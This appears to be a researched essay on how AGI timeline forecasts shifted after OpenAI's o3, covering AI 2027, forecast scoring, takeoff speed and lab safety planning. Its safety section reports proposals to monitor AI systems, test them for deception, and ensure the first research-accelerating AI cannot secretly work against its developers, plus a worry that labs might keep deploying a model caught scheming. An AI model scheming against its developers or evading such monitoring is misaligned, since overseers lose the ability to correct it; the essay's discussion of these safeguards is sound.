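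The statistician Radford Neal replied that someone had invented it sooner. Robert Gallager published the same method in 1962 for decoding error-correcting codes, and Neal had recognised the connection in 1996. Another commenter pointed out that an AI able to read the whole literature could have found Gallager's paper for anyone with a probability problem. This answers the example well, but it does not show that every missing idea is already in an old paper.

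Lifland did not think his method required AGI to come from existing paradigms. He guessed that very cheap experiments would make new paradigms arrive more often. But he agreed that his method would not be very informative if AI needed a shift as large as the one to language models before it could speed up research much, and if benchmark trends could not predict that shift. Kokotajlo was less sympathetic and called new paradigms a "mediocre addition" to the list of gaps, because language models had so often done things that experts said they never could. Someone answered that these past surprises do not establish that the current approach will reach AGI within two or three years. That is a fair objection to confidence in any single date, and it applies equally to forecasts of a long delay.

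Sotala himself was not convinced, because training an AI to run a start-up might mean waiting years to see whether the company succeeds, and even then nobody would know which decisions had mattered. He also thought people underestimated the time between a working idea and a reliable product. Chain-of-thought prompting was simple, yet getting from the 2022 paper to o1 took about two years. Other commenters argued that researchers at the big labs already had more ideas than compute to test them, so automated engineers would help less than Lifland assumed.

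Another argument for short timelines was based on money. One commenter expected training systems to grow rapidly until about 2028 or 2029, then only at the pace of the chip industry unless AI had become enormously profitable. The commenter therefore put most of the probability of AGI before 2030, and less in the decade after. This reasoning can concentrate a forecast in a few years without the forecaster claiming to know what AI systems still lacked.

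### Who changed their dates

The heads of the AI companies changed their public statements most. In November 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI said only that the rate of progress continued. In January he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" in January. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that month that he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was two or three years away. The timing is consistent with o3 having prompted these changes, but all three also knew about their own companies' unreleased work and had investors to persuade.

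Forecasters who already had short timelines hardly changed them after o3. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped Lifland develop the gaps argument, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* just after the announcement. Its median forecast was the end of 2027 for AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Jurkovic had not "updated much" on o3. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 both before o3 and in January 2025.

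The gaps argument had more effect on these people than o3 did. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland moved his forecast from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024 because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than expected and RE-Bench scores were higher than expected. Two months later, Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 and gave the gaps argument as his main reason. He added that the slowdown in ordinary training had probably made him more receptive to it.

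Bets that might have tested how firmly people held these views were hard to arrange. One reader offered Jurkovic a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029. Jurkovic declined, partly because it was unclear whether money would still matter or either of them would be alive to collect.

### AI 2027 and the later revisions

Lifland's method became one of two forecasting models behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of that year. *AI 2027* described AI taking over its own research during 2027. One model used benchmarks and gaps, while the other extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI could complete. Their medians for a "superhuman coder" were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he thought the models might be flawed or incomplete. His median for AGI was a year later.

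The *AI 2027* scenario was set in 2027 because that was the single most likely year for AGI. The median was later, because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a few years before it. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the forecast from a newer model, which made the team's change of mind look larger than it was.

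The medians still moved a lot. In the table, AGI for Kokotajlo and Lifland means AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than Jurkovic's.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | – |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | End of 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
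| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January to February 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | End of 2029 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance by end of 2027 (team's range) | 35–65% chance by end of 2027 (team's range) | End of 2027 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after corrections to the model, which the pseudonymous critic titotal had criticized in detail, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reasoning he broadly agreed with. Jurkovic said the date changed to 2029 because the 2025 benchmark predictions had been slightly too high and the progress had affected the real world less than expected.

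In spring 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo estimated the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the task length he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. These inputs are partly impressions, and people can find them hard to estimate precisely. One commenter on the update first placed their own coding forecast near Kokotajlo's, then decided on a second look that it was close to Lifland's.

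By August the team had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI was speeding up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. The new methods shortened their timelines only slightly.

The large change in forecasts came in November, when METR estimated that AI was already substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Jurkovic's forecast returned to the end of 2027 for the same reason. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the Lifland and Halstead team's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large research speed-up by November.

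These forecasters are back near the dates they gave in the winter of the o3 announcement, but they now rely on evidence that did not exist then, much of it from one report about one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them were correcting for things they should have noticed months before.

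### How the forecasts scored

It is too early to judge AGI forecasts for 2027 or later, but people also made shorter-range predictions around the time of o3. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the 2023 survey.

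| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | About 25% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
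| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. The revenue forecast was much too low, and the survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. On RE-Bench, models passed the human baseline in time for Lifland's schedule. Their score of 1.13 was still well below the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, so whether they had saturated the benchmark depends on how saturation is defined.

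People with short timelines did no better on these questions than people with longer ones. That makes sense if they disagreed mainly about what the benchmarks mean. Lifland and Erdil could expect similar scores for 2025 and still be decades apart on when AGI would arrive, because Erdil thought high scores were weaker evidence of progress towards it than Lifland did.

*AI 2027* made more demanding predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. A critic noted that, by the team's own estimate, the boost AI gave to people's work was only 17% of the predicted level. For a while, the complaint that measured skills run ahead of useful ones seemed right. That changed with METR's November estimate, which put the speed-up in research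 about five months ahead of the scenario.

Over a longer period, forecasters more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 forecast, which extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, was also too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

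## What o3 implied for takeoff speed and safety planning

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that is easier to check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% normally.

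In *o3, Oh My*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, quoted a pseudonymous commentator, Teortaxes, who thought the world was already in the early stages of a slow takeoff. A reader replied under the post that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. The reader assumed that superintelligence would make output double in a year or less. For takeoff to be slow, weaker AI systems would first have to spread through the economy and double its output, and they won't have time if superintelligence is only a few years away. On this view, shorter timelines make a fast takeoff more likely, even if AI improves smoothly.

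Christiano roughly worked out the dividing line in a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, people produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year. In the year AI output goes from 100 to 300, total output doubles from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was about 101, so with a little ordinary growth, the economy has also just doubled over those four years. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 12.5 units, and the economy has hardly grown before then.

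AI companies' revenue has recently grown more than threefold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and an annualised 8 times for the part of 2026 that he covers. This points to a fast takeoff only if the growth continues until AI produces a large share of world output, and revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI produces. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post tried a similar test with Nvidia's market value and found the result close to the threshold, but doubted that anyone would finish collecting the statistics during a very fast takeoff.

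### Automating AI research first

AI might speed up its own development before it is good at everything. One reader of *o3, Oh My* proposed the term "narrow AGI" for a system that matches people in programming and mathematics. The reader thought such a system could fully automate AI research and development, a threshold used by Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds. o3 had not reached that threshold, but another upgrade or two might be enough, and the system could then help develop the abilities it still lacked.

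Programming and mathematics scores alone do not show that o3 could do research, because researchers also decide which experiments are worth running, and the scores did not measure that.

Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress speeds up, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose automated researchers take 12 months to build successors that work twice as fast. If each improvement needs the same amount of research, the next takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and the whole series fits into two years. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, every generation takes 12 months and progress never accelerates.

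Computing power is another limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI could improve very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The chips limit how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new model can take months. According to the report, both limits would probably slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. Takeoff is less abrupt in Davidson's earlier model, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises. There, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

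Sceptics also expected the need for research judgement to slow progress, because labs already had more ideas than they could test. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought choosing the wrong ideas to test was especially wasteful when an idea might only work at large scale.

Some later evidence supports the sceptics. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Faster programming lets people test more bad ideas, but this helps less than knowing in advance which ideas are bad.

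### Whether o3 was already self-improvement

Mowshowitz suggested that a mild form of self-improvement might already have begun. He wrote that if OpenAI got o3 mainly by training on data that o1 had generated, that was "rather directly a form of slow takeoff and recursive self-improvement", but said he did not know whether this had happened.

OpenAI had said only that it scaled up reinforcement learning. o3 had therefore certainly learned from its own attempts, which are AI-written text, but it may not have learned from o1's finished answers. In the comment that Willison quoted, gwern assumed that o3 had learned from those answers, and Teortaxes thought the two models differed little except in their training data. Neither offered evidence from inside OpenAI.

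The proposed loop resembles an older idea of Christiano's, in which a developer repeats this kind of distillation so that each model starts from what the previous one could reach only by thinking for a long time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that the effect of using inference this way could range from a revival of ordinary scaling to recursive self-improvement.

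Even if o1 did write o3's training data, people still designed and ran the training. Having each model write training data for the next can improve the models without shortening the time between them, and a fast takeoff requires that time to shrink. Mowshowitz expected a similar jump from o3 to o4 to take substantially longer unless o3 contributed meaningfully to the research, partly because OpenAI could not keep multiplying the amount it spent on each task.

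gwern speculated, in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, that OpenAI's staff might feel they had "broken out", and that o4 or o5 could automate AI research. An edit to the comment made clear that gwern did not personally think OpenAI was about to achieve AGI. Almost two years later, no model has fully automated AI research.

### How many AI workers a lab could afford

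Some people feared that the developer of the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, replied in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that reasoning models made this much less plausible, because a developer could not afford many copies if the first AGI were as expensive to run as o3 at its high-compute setting.

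At ARC Prize's latest estimate of $4,560 per puzzle for o3's expensive setting, a billion dollars buys about 220,000 answers. At the cheap setting's $27 per puzzle, it buys about 37 million. If, purely for illustration, a day of research takes as much thinking as 100 puzzles and a working year has 250 days, a billion dollars would pay for about nine AI researchers for a year at the expensive setting, or about 1,500 at the cheap one.

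High prices would not last long, though. Kidd noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget that pays for nine researchers would pay for almost 900 after two years and almost 9,000 after three. The price of a given ability falls faster than the price of the best model, since people will want the next expensive model once the current one is cheap. That demand might keep the most capable systems scarce for a year or two, but a lab could still assemble a large workforce of slightly weaker ones.

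gwern drew almost the opposite conclusion from high prices. If a model is very expensive to run, its developer has a reason not to sell access at all, and can use it to train a cheaper successor instead. Outsiders might then never see the models in between. Expensive inference could therefore make a takeoff harder to notice without making it much slower.

Kidd also wrote that a reasoning model may be smaller than an ordinary model of equal ability, which would make it easier to steal. But a thief without a lot of computing power would not get much work out of it.

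### What people proposed to do

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *What's the short timeline plan?* He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at an AI lab by 2027, and expected labs to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He had previously given about a 30% chance that using inference compute effectively would be an obstacle to AGI, but o1 and o3 had convinced him that it probably wouldn't be.

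Hobbhahn imagined a lab that expects AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan he gives it, but won't accept more than three months' delay. He did not think anyone had a good enough plan to give it. He wanted AI companies to publish detailed plans, without any secrets, so that governments, academics and the public could criticise them.

Hobbhahn's own draft had two minimum requirements. By the time AI could replace a top researcher, labs should be able to protect their models from theft by capable state hackers. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not secretly work against its developers, or must at least fail if it does. The lab could then use it to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in less than a year. To get there, he proposed more work on monitoring AI systems, restricting what they can do, and testing them for deception. He compared the draft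 to a plan for a car that includes brakes but not yet seatbelts.

A commenter named Akash pointed out that the plan assumed governments would not react in time. Akash thought this assumption was reasonable, but said the plan left out work that could make governments more likely to act, and to act well. Akash suggested demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding in advance what the other labs should do if one lab gets far ahead. Others added that a lab under competitive pressure might keep using a model even after catching it scheming, and that only governments could end the race.

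Another commenter objected to the tone of Hobbhahn's claim that a plan without all the measures in his first layer would very likely be catastrophic, arguing that good monitoring might be enough by itself for the first such AI. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept, which is much easier to defend.

In the thread, a former Google employee trusted Google's security more than the US government's. Someone replied that, by Google's own safety framework, its protection was below the third level of a five-level scale, while Hobbhahn's security requirement was at least the fourth.

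Jurkovic's advice was more for individuals. Jurkovic argued that before AI takes over most research, the priority is to find safe ways to delegate research to it. Afterwards, much depends on how labs divide their computing power, since devoting 25% of it to safety research could lead to a very different outcome from devoting 0.1%.

Jurkovic expected outsiders without money or connections to have little influence, and recommended joining the few organisations that would have some. Jurkovic advised people who stayed outside to multiply the importance of their research by the chance that a lab would use it, to make a plan for each year, and to skip preparatory steps where possible, such as by considering applying to an AGI lab immediately instead of spending a year at an ordinary machine-learning company to build credentials.

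This advice makes sense if AGI is three years away, but some of it has significant drawbacks if AGI takes 15. Jurkovic acknowledged that projects that take a long time to produce results still had some value. Other recommendations, such as looking after one's health and avoiding debt, are sensible on any timeline.

### Coding speed and research speed in 2026

These plans depended on when AI would begin to speed up AI research. By 2026 people were trying to measure this, but many of the figures covered only programming, which overstates the effect on research as a whole. If a researcher spends half the week programming and AI makes that part four times faster, the same work takes 62.5% of the time, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the researcher's speed. If experiments have to wait for computing power, the gain is smaller still.

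The most careful measurements found that AI had small effects on programming speed. In an early-2025 study by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In its follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI made returning developers 18% quicker and new recruits 4% quicker, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains could be much higher, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI.

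| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, new recruits | Programming | 1.04 times |
| METR, returning developers | Programming | 1.22 times |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Programming at AGI companies | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Programming, as reported by staff | 4 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2026 | All the labour in AI research | 1.7 times |

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times, and seven months later they reported 4 times. Such surveys are weak evidence, as METR (2026) argued in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February. METR criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. But it also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

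Anthropic's code output had risen too, but Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this did not show an equal rise in research speed, though others at METR disagreed. When code takes less effort to produce, people write code that they would not have bothered with before. Similarly, one reader of Kwa's post said that their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

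The AI Futures Project extrapolated from the programming estimates. Its simplest model subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo started from a speed-up of 2, assumed that the result doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation of programming would correspond to a speed-up of 20. After subtracting one, this means growing from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from METR's 1.22 instead adds about 11 months, so whether the growth continues matters more than even a large disagreement about the current speed-up.

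METR's November 2026 finding of a substantial speed-up at Anthropic was more important because it concerned research as a whole. It supports the idea that AI can accelerate research before becoming fully general, but it can't show whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner, as a fast takeoff requires.

World output is still growing far slower than 19% a year, so by Christiano's definition, the slow takeoff that Teortaxes saw in December 2024 has not yet happened. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 and superintelligence follows quickly, the reply to Teortaxes will probably prove right, because the economy will have had almost no time to double first.
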